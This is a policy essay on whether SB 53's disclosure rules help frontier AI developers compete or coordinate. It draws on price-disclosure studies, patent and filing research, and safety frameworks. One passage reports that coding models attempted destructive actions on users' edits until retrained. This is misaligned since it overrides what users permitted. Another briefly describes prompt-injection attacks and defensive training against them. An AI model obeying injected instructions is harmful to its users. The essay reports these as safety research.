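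Karnofsky described a problem that clearer writing would not solve. He said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them would have meant a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, a company that makes a definite promise based on a measurement has a reason to want a particular result. OpenAI has said it will make the "in conjunction with" condition explicit in future versions of its framework, but the promise will still depend on a capability that OpenAI said in February it had no robust way to test.

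The strength of the incentive depends on the consequences of a breach. Gallagher argues that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million does little to deter a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. If so, it should also do little to encourage vague drafting. Companies probably worry more about the public accusation and the legal proceedings that may follow, including suits under older laws, where a published safety promise might be evidence that the company misled people.

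New York's requirement to describe the ten subjects "in detail" gives regulators some ground for rejecting an empty framework, and the Illinois audits will add outside review. Gallagher doubts that audits alone will help, since an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding document will usually find that it has complied. Gallagher proposes that someone other than the company write the standards, as an independent board overseen by a federal regulator does for American company accounts. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued against legislators writing standards into law because the technology is changing too fast for anyone to know which standards are best. A board could revise its rules more quickly than a legislature, but there is not yet a reliable test to write into the rules for some of the most important dangers, a difficulty OpenAI reported with autonomy.

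## Does publishing terms and prices sharpen competition or help sellers coordinate?

SB 53 claims that transparency can advance competition. The usual argument for this is that buyers who can easily compare offers will choose the best one, so sellers have to cut prices or improve their terms to keep customers. But sellers can also see the terms and prices their rivals publish. If they are keeping prices high by watching one another, publication helps them notice a rival's discount sooner, and a seller that expects rivals to notice a discount quickly has less reason to offer one.

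Researchers have measured both effects. After governments ordered sellers to publish prices, petrol stations' margins rose by about 9% in Chile, while supermarket prices fell by 4 to 5% in Israel. SB 53 does not require frontier AI developers to publish prices, so the best guide to how such a requirement would affect their market is what happened in other industries and why.

### Why sellers avoid discounts that rivals notice quickly

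Suppose two companies sell the same product and share the market equally at a high price. They have no agreement, but each expects the other to answer any undercutting with a price war. Call each company's profit 1 a month. A company that secretly charges slightly less than its rival wins all the customers and earns almost 2 a month. After T months the rival finds out and starts the price war, and neither company earns anything from then on.

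A profit next month is worth less than the same profit today. The discount factor, d, measures how much less: if d is 0.9, a profit of 1 next month is worth 0.9 now. Keeping the high price for ever is therefore worth

1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d),

and discounting in secret for T months is worth

2(1 + d + … + d^(T−1)) = 2(1 − d^T)/(1 − d).

Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as cutting it if 1 ≥ 2(1 − d^T), which simplifies to d^T ≥ 1/2. With d at 0.9 a month, this holds for T up to about six and a half months.

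| Months before the rival notices | d^T | Value of discounting | Value of keeping the high price | Does coordination hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 5.4 | 10 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 9.4 | 10 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | 10.4 | 10 | No |
| 8 | 0.43 | 11.4 | 10 | No |

A company will cut its price if it can hide the cut for eight months, but not if its rival notices after one month. A monthly discount factor of 0.9 would be very low if it reflected only interest, but it also includes the chance that a new product or competitor will end the arrangement anyway.

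More sellers make coordination harder. With n equal sellers, a seller that discounts multiplies its profit by n instead of 2, so the condition for sustaining the high price becomes d^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. Five sellers can sustain the high price only if they notice a discount within two months.

The example also assumes that all the rival's customers hear about the discount. If only a share s of them do, the discounter earns 1 + s a month and the condition becomes d^T ≥ s/(1 + s). If a quarter of them hear about it, coordination between two sellers can last even when discounts stay hidden from the rival for up to 15 months, compared with six months if all of them do. When a government publishes prices, it usually informs both buyers and sellers. Discounting then becomes more tempting because it attracts more customers, but the rival also finds out sooner, which makes it less tempting.

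*Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco 2018) presents a fuller model of the same two forces for petrol stations. In the model, the prices that two coordinating stations can sustain rise as the stations detect each other's discounts faster, and fall as more drivers know what each station charges. Both models show only when coordination could last, and neither predicts that sellers will coordinate in the first place.

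### Concrete in Denmark and petrol in Chile

In the early 1990s, Danish sellers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25% to 31% of the list price. Denmark's antitrust authority, the Competition Council, believed this secrecy was weakening competition. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and publish them plant by plant, roughly every quarter. It hoped building contractors would use the figures to shop around.

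Instead, the average price of the two grades rose by 15 to 20% in less than a year, when annual inflation was 1 to 2%, according to Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*. The clearest case was the area around Aarhus, Denmark's second city, where the sampled plants had nearly the whole market. Prices there rose by 20 to 25% between April and July 1994. The Council had released its January figures on 8 April and released the April figures on 5 July, so by early July each company had two sets of its rivals' discounts. Prices at the four plants had differed from their average by as much as 30%, but by late 1995 they were within 2 to 4% of it and the largest discounts had gone.

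The model suggests that publication, though slow by modern standards, was fast enough for sellers to coordinate. If a plant began discounting in February, just after the January sample, the discount would first appear in the April figures and reach rivals in July, five months later. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, d^T is 0.59, which is above one half.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the price rise. Danish construction was recovering in 1994, and concrete production rose by almost 20%. But production stayed below its 1991 level, and in 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more while using only about 41% of its capacity, so a shortage of capacity is unlikely. Wages barely moved, and the price of cement, the main ingredient, fell. The study's main weakness is that it has no prices from before publication or from regions where the Council published nothing.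 However, prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council had sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. This is roughly what one would expect if publication caused the rise. The Council ended publication in December 1996 after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

The companies would have struggled to collect these figures themselves. A seller that gives secret discounts has good reason to lie about them to its trade association, and Albaek and colleagues thought the Council would probably have objected to companies sharing prices this way. By publishing invoice prices, the Council gave each company information about its rivals that it could trust. A law that punishes false disclosures could likewise give AI developers reliable information about their rivals.

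From March 2012, Chile's government required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of a change at the pump. It added regions in stages over five months, which allowed Luco to make a better comparison, between stations already on the website and stations that had not yet joined. Margins, meaning the retail price minus the wholesale price and taxes, rose by about 9% on average, and by similar amounts at all four main brands.

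The effect varied by neighbourhood, with margins rising by around 12% in the poorest areas and falling by 4% in the richest. Using records of where people looked up petrol prices on a smartphone app, Luco found that margins rose with the amount of searching, then fell where people searched most. After Luco accounted for searching, income no longer had a clear effect. On a rough estimate, the average station gained about $27,000 in profit in 2013.

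This evidence is also limited because the whole country had joined the website by July 2012, which left only a few months for comparing regions with and without it. Luco still found a similar effect using only the data up to August. Another limit is that the search records do not show whether a user was a driver looking for cheap petrol or a station manager checking on competitors.

### Petrol in Germany and supermarkets in Israel

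Germany introduced a similar system for petrol stations in September 2013, with the opposite result. Stations had to report every price change in real time to a central database, and app developers could use the data for free if they passed it on to consumers. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared prices in Germany with those in France, which had not changed its rules. Disclosure lowered petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%, and after five months both reductions settled between 1 and 2%.

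Most of the price of fuel is tax and crude oil, so these reductions are a larger share of sellers' margins than of the price. Montag, summarising the research with slightly higher estimates, put the fall in petrol prices at four to six cents a litre, when sellers' margins were only around ten cents.

Petrol prices fell further than diesel prices, which helps to explain the result. The same stations sell both fuels, so they learned as much about rivals' prices for one as for the other. But diesel drivers in Germany drive about twice as far as petrol drivers and had paid more attention to prices before the database existed, so petrol drivers had more to learn from it. Prices also fell further when local radio stations began to broadcast where fuel was cheapest.

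German sellers, by contrast, gained little information from the public database. Germany's cartel office had found in 2011 that the large integrated oil companies already required their stations to collect local competitors' prices several times a day, so the companies would not have needed the database to coordinate.

From May 2015, Israeli supermarkets had to post the price of every item in their stores. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, compared those prices with four groups of prices that the rule had not affected: the chains' online prices, the prices of a set of products that the Israeli Consumer Council had long tracked, and the prices of the same products in exempt pharmacies and exempt small grocery shops. No group was a perfect comparison, but all four gave consistent results. Prices fell by 4 to 5%, mainly at the more expensive chains.

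Very few shoppers used the new price-comparison websites. But journalists used the published data to conduct price surveys much more cheaply, and discount chains cited these surveys in their advertisements. Shoppers could therefore learn which chain was cheap without looking up prices themselves. The chains also began charging the same price in all their branches, and Ater and Rigbi think they did so because customers could now see when their own branch charged more.

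| Market | What buyers gained | What sellers gained | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Quarterly invoice prices by plant | Rivals' secret discounts | Prices up 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol | Current prices, which many drivers did not look up | Rivals' prices within 15 minutes | Margins up about 9% |
| German petrol | Current prices through many apps | Little, since the large companies already tracked rivals | Petrol down 2.7%, diesel down 1.8%, then 1–2% |
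| Israeli supermarkets | Surveys and advertisements based on published prices | Probably little that a visit to the shop would not show | Prices down 4–5% |

The main difference between these cases is who learned more from publication. Prices rose when sellers learned their rivals' discounts and buyers made little use of the information, and fell when buyers learned more than sellers did. This explanation fits Denmark and Germany very well. It fits Chile less well because stations there could already read nearby rivals' signs, so the website can only have made monitoring faster and wider. In Israel, the number of products probably mattered too, because supermarkets would have to match thousands of prices to coordinate, whereas two concrete plants can do so by matching prices on two grades.

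*When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026), the published version of the German research, concluded that disclosure lowers prices more when consumers know little beforehand, when there are many sellers and when information campaigns accompany it. But taking information away from sellers does not always help buyers. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) studied a petrol market in which one company lost access to detailed data on rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement, while the others kept it. Price competition weakened. They argue that this happened because a seller that cannot see its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own price, which leads to higher margins.

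Sellers can also change their behaviour once prices are public. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, a study of a later German reform, describes how fuel stations went from one cycle of price rises and cuts a day to seven or eight. They were changing prices more than 20 times a day before new rules took effect in 2026, so a driver who checked an app at breakfast could easily find a different price after work.

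### Why American regulators stopped long-distance carriers filing their prices

All four of these governments were trying to make prices more visible. In the 1990s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, concluded that long-distance telephone prices were too visible. Carriers had to file tariffs, public schedules of their rates, terms and conditions, with the FCC. When a single company dominated long-distance calls, these filings helped the FCC check that the company treated customers equally. By 1996 the FCC thought competition could mostly ensure equal treatment.

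The FCC's *Policy and Rules Concerning the Interstate, Interexchange Marketplace* (1996) ordered carriers without market power to cancel their tariffs for domestic long-distance services within nine months and barred them from voluntarily filing new ones. A 1997 order with the same title restated the agency's reasons. The FCC expected the end of tariffs to deter tacit coordination on prices, and feared that carriers free to choose whether to file tariffs would use them to send price signals to one another.

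Another reason was that the FCC wanted customers to be able to rely on the deals they had made, as they could in an unregulated market. Under the filed-rate doctrine, a filed tariff overrode any private agreement that differed from it, so a carrier could promise a customer one rate, file a higher one, and then charge the higher rate unless it was unreasonable or unlawful.

A critic in the trade publication Lightwave accepted the order's aim but doubted that the order would achieve it. *The politics of regulatory discretion* quotes the FCC's prediction that carriers unable to read their rivals' tariffs would be "more likely to initiate price reductions". It replies that carriers have other ways to communicate, and that any carrier wanting to collude tacitly could do so through a web page.

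The FCC changed its mind twice about whether carriers should have to disclose their rates publicly. Its 1996 order ended tariff filing but still required carriers to make their rates and terms available to the public in at least one place, partly so that customers could compare them. Opponents pointed out that rivals could use this information to coordinate just as easily as they could use filed tariffs. After a court suspended the order in February 1997, the FCC dropped the public disclosure requirement for most services that August. It returned to the question in *Nondominant Interexchange Carriers* (1999), and carriers later had to disclose their rates again, this time on the web.

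The FCC's orders are weaker evidence than the four price studies because the FCC was predicting what carriers would do. But the orders do show that a regulator with long experience of public tariffs took the danger of coordination seriously, and how hard it is to give customers a public price list that competitors cannot use.

### What buyers and sellers of AI already know

The large AI developers publish price lists, though no law requires them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge software developers by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. They charge more for text the model produces than for text the customer sends it. They also post their consumer subscription prices, standard terms of service and rules on permitted use. Competitors can read all of this, and comparison websites list many of the prices side by side.

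Contracts with large customers are mostly private. A bank or a government department will often negotiate with a developer's sales team, and the contract may include a volume discount, a minimum level of spending, guaranteed capacity, limits on how long the developer keeps the customer's data, and rules on who pays if something goes wrong. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to developers' models, and they can include a discount on a model in a much larger computing bill. The gap between list prices and what large customers pay could be as wide as it was for Danish concrete, but outsiders have no reliable way to find out.

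The list prices do not look much like the result of coordination. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023, and $1.25 for the much more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic cut the price of Opus, then its most expensive line of models, by two-thirds in November 2025. But the cost of running models of a given ability has also fallen, and price lists don't show how much of that saving developers kept, so these cuts don't prove that competition is strong.

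Open-weight models, whose weights developers release for others to run, probably put more pressure on prices. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so buyers can compare their prices directly, and a developer with a closed model will struggle to charge much more unless its model is clearly better. There are fewer alternatives at the frontier, so a developer with the best model for a difficult task may be able to charge a high price without coordinating with its rivals.

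Prices per token are also hard for buyers to compare, because one model may use several times as many tokens as another on the same task. The model with the lower price per token can therefore cost more to use. This also makes it harder for sellers to coordinate. Sellers of identical concrete can settle on one price, but AI developers would need a shared idea of how much less a slower or weaker model should cost, and they would have to revise it with each new release.

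The coordination model gives a rough estimate of how much frequent releases hinder coordination. If the chance of a disruptive new AI model lowers the monthly discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8, two sellers can sustain a high price only if they notice price cuts within three months instead of six. Fast growth in demand makes a high price easier to sustain, because it raises future profits relative to what a seller can gain by cutting its price today.

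Long contracts also matter. A developer that wins a customer with a one-year contract keeps that customer for the year, even if its rival learns the price the next day. In the extreme case where it signs up the whole market for a year, T is effectively 12 and d^T is 0.28, well below one half. Publishing the contract would not change this, but it would help the rival respond when the next large contract came up.

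### What SB 53's list can do, and what publishing contracts would change

A developer can publish all seven of SB 53's service details without revealing any prices or discounts, so rivals cannot use the list to monitor one another's prices.

The service details do not give buyers much either. Having the basic facts in one place may save a small company some time, and a hospital or a law firm needs to know whether a developer permits its intended use before it spends money building on the model. But the large developers already published their usage rules. Rivals may find ideas worth copying in the list, but the service details do almost nothing to make developers compete on price. This part of the Act therefore gives little support to the Legislature's claim about competition.

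For the same reason, adding list prices to the seven items would probably change little. It would matter mainly for a developer that quotes prices only on request.

A duty to publish negotiated prices would have much larger effects, some of them bad for customers. Smaller customers would learn what larger ones pay and could ask for the same. Large customers can already invite several developers to bid, so they would have less to learn, as German diesel drivers did compared with petrol drivers. Developers would learn a great deal. They may already hear about a rival's offer from a customer who wants a better one, but that customer has reason to exaggerate, and a published contract would show the actual price. The result would be close to what happened in Denmark, because the few sellers would gain more useful information than their many customers.

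American railways are an even closer comparison, because Congress required them to disclose the terms of contracts with individual customers. Albaek and colleagues cite two studies of these rules, both of which concluded that disclosure directly raised freight rates by making tacit collusion easier. Railways sell a standardised service on fixed routes with few competitors, so coordination was probably easier for them than it would be for AI developers. Still, the result suggests that disclosing contract terms can help sellers coordinate.

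Publication could also discourage discounts even if developers don't coordinate. If a developer gives one bank 40% off and every other bank can see it, the developer has to defend the difference or extend the discount to all, so it may decide not to offer the discount at all. The Israeli chains moved to uniform prices after disclosure, and their prices fell on average, so uniform prices don't necessarily hurt buyers. But the chains served households that could not negotiate, and a large AI customer that now gets a good deal might well pay more.

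The effect would depend on who had to publish, how soon, and in how much detail. If only large frontier developers had to publish, smaller competitors could read their contracts without revealing their own, and the petrol case that Byrne and colleagues studied suggests that unequal access to price information can soften competition. A delay would help protect secret discounts. For a seller that values next month's profit at 90% of this month's, a discount that stays hidden for a year is well worth offering, so figures published a year late would be much less useful for policing discounts than Denmark's quarterly figures. Averages across all developers would hide individual discounts even better, while still giving a customer some idea of whether its own price was reasonable.

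If legislators want to help customers compare offers, they would do better to start with negotiated terms other than price. Buyers would benefit from knowing how long developers usually agree to keep customers' data, what level of service they guarantee and how much liability they accept. Publishing these terms also carries some risk of coordination, because rivals would see them and might settle on the same ungenerous ones. But a developer could still cut its price to win a customer without the published terms revealing the cut to rivals.

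## Do products become more alike when developers must describe them?

A developer can use a rival's published description to decide what to build and what to charge. If developers copy whatever the others describe, customers may have to choose between nearly identical models. But a developer that knows what its rivals offer may prefer to build something different. Studies of patents and company accounts found that disclosure tends to make distant competitors more alike and close competitors slightly less alike. The reports required by SB 53 contain much less information that rivals can use than a patent does, so any effect on frontier models is probably small.

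AI products can become alike in their features, their conditions of use or their technical approach. Features are what a customer can see a model do, such as writing software or reading images. The technical approach is how the developer builds and tests the model, most of which customers never see. Products can become alike in one of these ways without becoming alike in the others. For example, two developers could train their models in almost the same way but sell one to programmers and the other to hospitals.

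### Why a company might copy a rival or avoid it

Suppose two rival companies can each build either a coding assistant or a legal one. A lone seller would earn 100 from coding or 60 from law. If both companies sold the same product, they would cut prices until each earned 30% of what a lone seller would.

| Rival builds | Company earns from coding | Company earns from law |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 30 | 60 |
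| Legal assistant | 100 | 18 |

If the rival keeps its plans secret, the company has to guess. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival is building a coding assistant, it expects to earn 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51 from coding and 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 18 = 47.4 from law. It chooses coding, and seven times in ten it ends up with the same product as its rival. If the rival publishes its plans first, the company can always choose the other product, so disclosure in this example makes the products less alike and raises the company's expected earnings to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72.

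Companies are more likely to imitate a rival when similar products compete less fiercely and when disclosure shows that an idea works. Suppose two sellers in the same market would each earn 70% of what a sole seller would. A company knows its rival is building a coding assistant but thinks the assistant has only an even chance of finding customers. Copying it is then worth 35% of a sole seller's earnings on average, so the company prefers to build a product for law. If the rival's report shows that the assistant is a success, copying it is worth the full 70%, and the company does so.

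Companies lose little by using the same technical methods, because customers rarely choose a model by how its developer trained it. A cheaper training method is therefore worth copying even from the closest competitor. Disclosure could make conditions of use either more or less alike. Copying a rival's restriction takes almost no effort and makes a company easier to defend if something goes wrong, but a looser rule may win customers whom the rival turns away.

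### Earlier publication of patents

The best evidence comes from the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999. It required the American patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Before that, an application stayed secret until the office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average.

In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) studied 316,563 American patents with applications filed between 1998 and 2003. Each had a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which had published applications at 18 months since it opened in 1977. The law changed only when the American twin was published. By comparing how each twin's influence changed after the law, the researchers could rule out a change in the inventions' quality as the explanation.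 They estimated the gain in time at about two years in this working paper and about 1.5 years in the published version (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu 2023).

To measure similarity, they used the codes that patent offices assign for technical fields, of which there are 7,154. They treated each patent as a list, N, of the share of its codes in each field, and calculated the cosine similarity between two patents i and j:

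similarity = (Nᵢ · Nⱼ) / (|Nᵢ| × |Nⱼ|)

Two patents score 0 if they share no field and 1 if they have the same mix of fields. A patent split evenly between two fields scores about 0.71 when compared with a patent wholly in one of them. The researchers compared each patent with those that other owners filed in the same broad area 19 to 36 months later, and ranked these later patents from most distant to closest.

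| Later patents, ranked by closeness | Similarity without the change | Effect of earlier publication |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.108 | +12.0% |
| 75th percentile | 0.289 | +3.4% |
| 95th percentile, among the closest | 0.611 | −2.1% |

Inventors seem to have borrowed from work somewhat different from their own and avoided work that was almost the same. The changes in similarity are small, about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fall among the closest patents may be an underestimate, because the general spread of knowledge would have made them more similar too. American patents also received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and their first few citations came 25 to 29% sooner.

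Hegde and colleagues argue that American publication gave inventors new information even though the European office had already published these inventions, because inventors mostly search close to home. They have some good evidence for this. The effect on citations was larger when they used Japanese twins, which few American inventors could read, instead of European ones. There was almost no effect for patents filed through an international system that passes applications directly to national offices. A false start date in 1999 also produced no effect on citations or similarity, as expected if the law was the cause.

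Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed the law, writing to the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and stifle the flow of inventions. That does not seem to have happened overall. American patenting rose by about 6%, and companies whose patents the law exposed sooner increased their research spending. But the new patents drew on a narrower range of earlier fields on average, and their owners renewed them less often. Hegde and colleagues interpret this as inventors taking smaller steps from what others had published, which is a kind of convergence.

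The legal scholar Roin raised a different objection in 2005, that patents do little to spread research knowledge in the first place. In surveys, however, many inventors said they do learn from patents. *Forced Out of the Closet*, which used American patents from 1976 to 1996, predicted that the law would speed the spread of knowledge and affect major inventions most, because they take longest to get through the patent office. *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, by Baruffaldi and Simeth, also examined how technical information spreads under the same law, but with a different design that used the sharp change at the date the law took effect. The finding on close and distant patents is more specific and appears to rest on the twin study alone.

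Two features of patents limit how far the finding applies to AI. A patent applicant must explain an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and no transparency report gives that much detail. Patent offices also reject applications too close to earlier ones, so an inventor who sees a near-duplicate has a legal reason to work on something different. A developer that sees a rival's coding assistant can usually build another, and its only concern is whether customers will want both.

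### What companies do after reading rivals' filings

Company filings are closer to a system card than patents are, because they describe a business and nobody gets an exclusive right in return. In *Information flows among rivals and corporate investment*, Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020) studied who reads these filings by matching internet addresses to companies in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's log of downloads from its public database. They identified 579 companies that read their rivals' filings between 2004 and 2015. They defined rivals by the similarity of the product descriptions in their annual reports, and had 252,370 observations, each covering one pair of rivals in one year.

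When a company read more of a rival's filings than in other years, its investment afterwards became more similar to the rival's, while its products became less similar. For each standard deviation of extra reading, the index of similarity in capital spending rose by 0.006 and the index for research spending by 0.005. Product similarity fell by 0.008 after one year and by 0.017 after three. This is roughly what one would expect if companies use rivals' filings to judge how much to spend, then spend it on slightly different products.

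These effects are very small. Sharing an auditor, which is not an obvious influence on strategy, is associated with a rise of 0.068 in the same index of capital spending, more than ten times the rise associated with the extra reading. The result for research spending also depends partly on a few extreme values.

As with patents, the direction of the effect depended on how similar the rivals were to begin with. Three years after the extra reading, the estimates imply that product similarity fell by about 0.026 for pairs that started one standard deviation more alike than average, and rose by about 0.004 for pairs that started one standard deviation less alike. In a related result, *Information, Competition, and Investment Sensitivity to Peer Stock Prices (2018)* reports that a company usually invests more when its peers' share prices rise, but less when the rise is at a threatening rival or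 an industry leader, apparently because some companies retreat when there is good news about a strong competitor.

The study of filings is weaker evidence than the patent study because no law changed who could read the filings. A company that has already decided to move away from a rival might well read the rival's filings to work out how to do it, so the decision could be causing the reading. Something similar clearly happens with takeovers. Bernard and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in reading a rival's filings was associated with 55 to 61% higher odds of buying that rival in the following year, and that downloads peaked in the month the buyer announced the deal.

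Companies' descriptions can also make products seem more different than they are, because a company that has read its rival's annual report may choose different words for much the same product. AI developers could do this too, so a model "for complex professional work" and one "for long-running agents" may differ mostly in their marketing.

### What a rival cannot learn by using the model

Rival developers gain little from the service details that SB 53 requires a company to publish, since they can find most of them on the company's website or by trying the model. They may learn something from the list of intended uses about which customers the company wants, but they can also learn this from its advertising. Requiring companies to publish these details is therefore unlikely to change how similar their products' features are.

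System cards contain more, though the most commercially valuable parts tend to be vague. Two examples from 2026 describe training in terms that any competitor would have guessed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trained its most capable broadly released model on "diverse datasets", filtered the data, and taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model as a proprietary mix of public and private material and text generated by other models.

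The more useful details concern how developers made their models safer or more reliable. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said its coding models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's changes. To correct this, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Someone using the finished product could notice that it rarely deleted their work, but could not tell why. The card's two-sentence description could give a rival's engineers a good idea of the fix.

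The Astra card gives a similar example for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in a web page or document for the model to read. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and reports that the model now resists 99.79% of such attacks in its own test, up from 96.23%. Rivals learn from this that the method is worth trying, although they would have to build the attacker themselves. They also learn how OpenAI restricts the model inside the company, including that it encrypts copies and requires the model to pass an evaluation before staff can use it.

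Some disclosures keep competitors from guessing wrong about how a model gained a skill. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's hacking skill probably came from the model's general ability and not from targeted training. A competitor could measure the skill by testing the model but would struggle to tell where it came from. If Anthropic is right, other developers should expect their own models to become better at hacking, whether they want this or not.

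SB 53 probably requires few of these details. The fix for destructive edits is unrelated to catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, so OpenAI published it by choice. A developer could also write the required risk summaries without explaining how it trained anything. The law therefore does little to help developers copy one another's technical approaches, even though that is where one would most expect copying. Safety testing is a partial exception, but whether copying makes developers' safety practices better or worse is a separate question.

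A rival can also learn more by using a developer's model than by reading about it. It can ask the model thousands of questions, study the answers, and train its own model on them if it is willing to ignore the terms of service.

### Conditions of use for four current models

Conditions of use are easier to compare because developers publish them in plain language. The table covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. It includes restrictions that developers build into the models or enforce with filters, because a refusal has the same effect on a customer as a written rule.

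| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Claude models | Common or different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking | Refuses advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit | Usage policy bars requests such as writing malware | Common aim; the exact limits may differ |
| Defensive security | Reviews and patches code | Policy permits work such as testing a website for weaknesses | Common |
| Trusted security specialists | Looser limits planned through OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Verified members get a less restricted version of Opus 5 | Common |
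| Biological weapons | Training to refuse harmful biological requests | Filters to block help with known weapons | Common aim |
| Biology useful for both good and harm | Wider refusals for users flagged as high risk | Opus 5.5 limits some research abilities; Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 have narrower filters | Different |

OpenAI and Anthropic handle hacking in nearly the same way. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of Astra does defensive work, and OpenAI intends to let trusted users do more, such as analysing malware. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* describes a Cyber Verification Program that already gives its members more freedom. One company may have copied the other, but they also faced the same problem. The ability to find a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief, so any developer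 with a capable enough model has reason to check who its customers are.

On biology, Anthropic's own models differ from each other as much as the companies do. Anthropic applies broader limits to Opus 5.5, which also restrict biology research that could do good. It gives Sonnet 5.5 only the filters it used for Opus 5 because, it says, Sonnet 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 at the kind of work needed to develop new weapons. OpenAI's published approach depends more on who the user is, with Astra becoming more cautious with people OpenAI has flagged. A biologist could therefore get different answers from Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a flagged user could get different answers from Astra than an unflagged colleague does.

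The two companies' conditions are less uniform than one would expect if developers mainly copied one another's published rules. In biology, Anthropic's conditions seem to be based on its own tests of each model. But this comparison covers only two companies at one point in time, so it can't show whether their rules were further apart a year ago.

The law may also make conditions more alike even if developers don't read each other's pages, because developers that must assess the same dangers in all three states will probably restrict the same uses. The California Legislature also encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures at least as good as industry best practice, which gives them a reason to check what others publish.

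### Separating disclosure from other causes

Frontier models were already much alike before any state required developers to describe them. Developers draw on the same published research, and when a method such as reinforcement learning for reasoning works at one company, others soon adopt it. Staff also take know-how with them when they move between companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. Customers want similar things too, so OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents.

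Shared tests also make products more alike. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their models against prompt injection with help from Gray Swan, a security company. If two developers improve their models until the models resist similar attacks, the models will respond to those attacks in similar ways, even if neither developer reads the other's results.

A simple comparison of models before and after January 2026 would count all of this as an effect of disclosure. Comparing companies that must publish system cards with companies that need not would not solve the problem either, because the law affects anyone who reads the cards, and developers in Beijing or Paris can read a Californian card as easily as developers in San Francisco can.

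A better study would compare facts instead of companies. Researchers could measure how alike pairs of models are on matters that developers began to describe only because of the law, and on matters that they still keep private. The effect of disclosure would be

(D₂₀₂₇ − D₂₀₂₅) − (P₂₀₂₇ − P₂₀₂₅),

where D is the average similarity on newly disclosed matters and P the average on private ones. If D rose from 0.50 to 0.60 while P rose from 0.40 to 0.47, disclosure would account for 0.03 of the increase and the other causes for the remaining 0.07. This works like the patent study, with the private matters in the place of the European twins. It assumes that both kinds would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which researchers could check by looking at several years before 2026. They would also need to treat close and distant rivals separately, because a rise for one and a fall for the other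 could cancel out in the average.

Finding enough matters to put in D is difficult because facts that large developers already published voluntarily cannot show the mandate's effect. Researchers would also have to measure the private matters from the models' behaviour, since the companies don't describe those matters.

Records of who reads system cards would help researchers study whether disclosure makes products more alike, as they did for company filings. Each developer hosts its own cards and sees only its own visitors. If a state collected the reports on one website and gave researchers the access logs, they could check whether a developer's models changed after its staff read about a rival's. Until then, researchers could track individual ideas. For example, OpenAI published its fix for destructive edits on 5 February 2026. Researchers could test whether other companies' coding models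 later improved more on that problem than on comparable faults with no published fix.

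## Does seeing rivals' safety practices raise or lower standards?

Publishing safety frameworks gives careless developers something to copy, but it may also show more careful ones how little their rivals do. So far, developers have copied the structure of one another's frameworks more than the demanding commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have also added provisions about rivals' conduct to their own rules, partly so that they can do less if others do less. Publication can also reveal how capable a rival's models are, and some theorists think this knowledge is more dangerous than knowing how the rival protects them.

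### How comparison could raise standards

Outsiders can rank developers only if they can see what each one does. A poor ranking may embarrass executives, and engineers who care about safety may prefer to work for a higher-ranked company. A bank choosing between two models may ask why one supplier hires outside testers and the other doesn't. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer may also improve its practices because it wants to be seen as the best, especially after a competitor has publicly done better.

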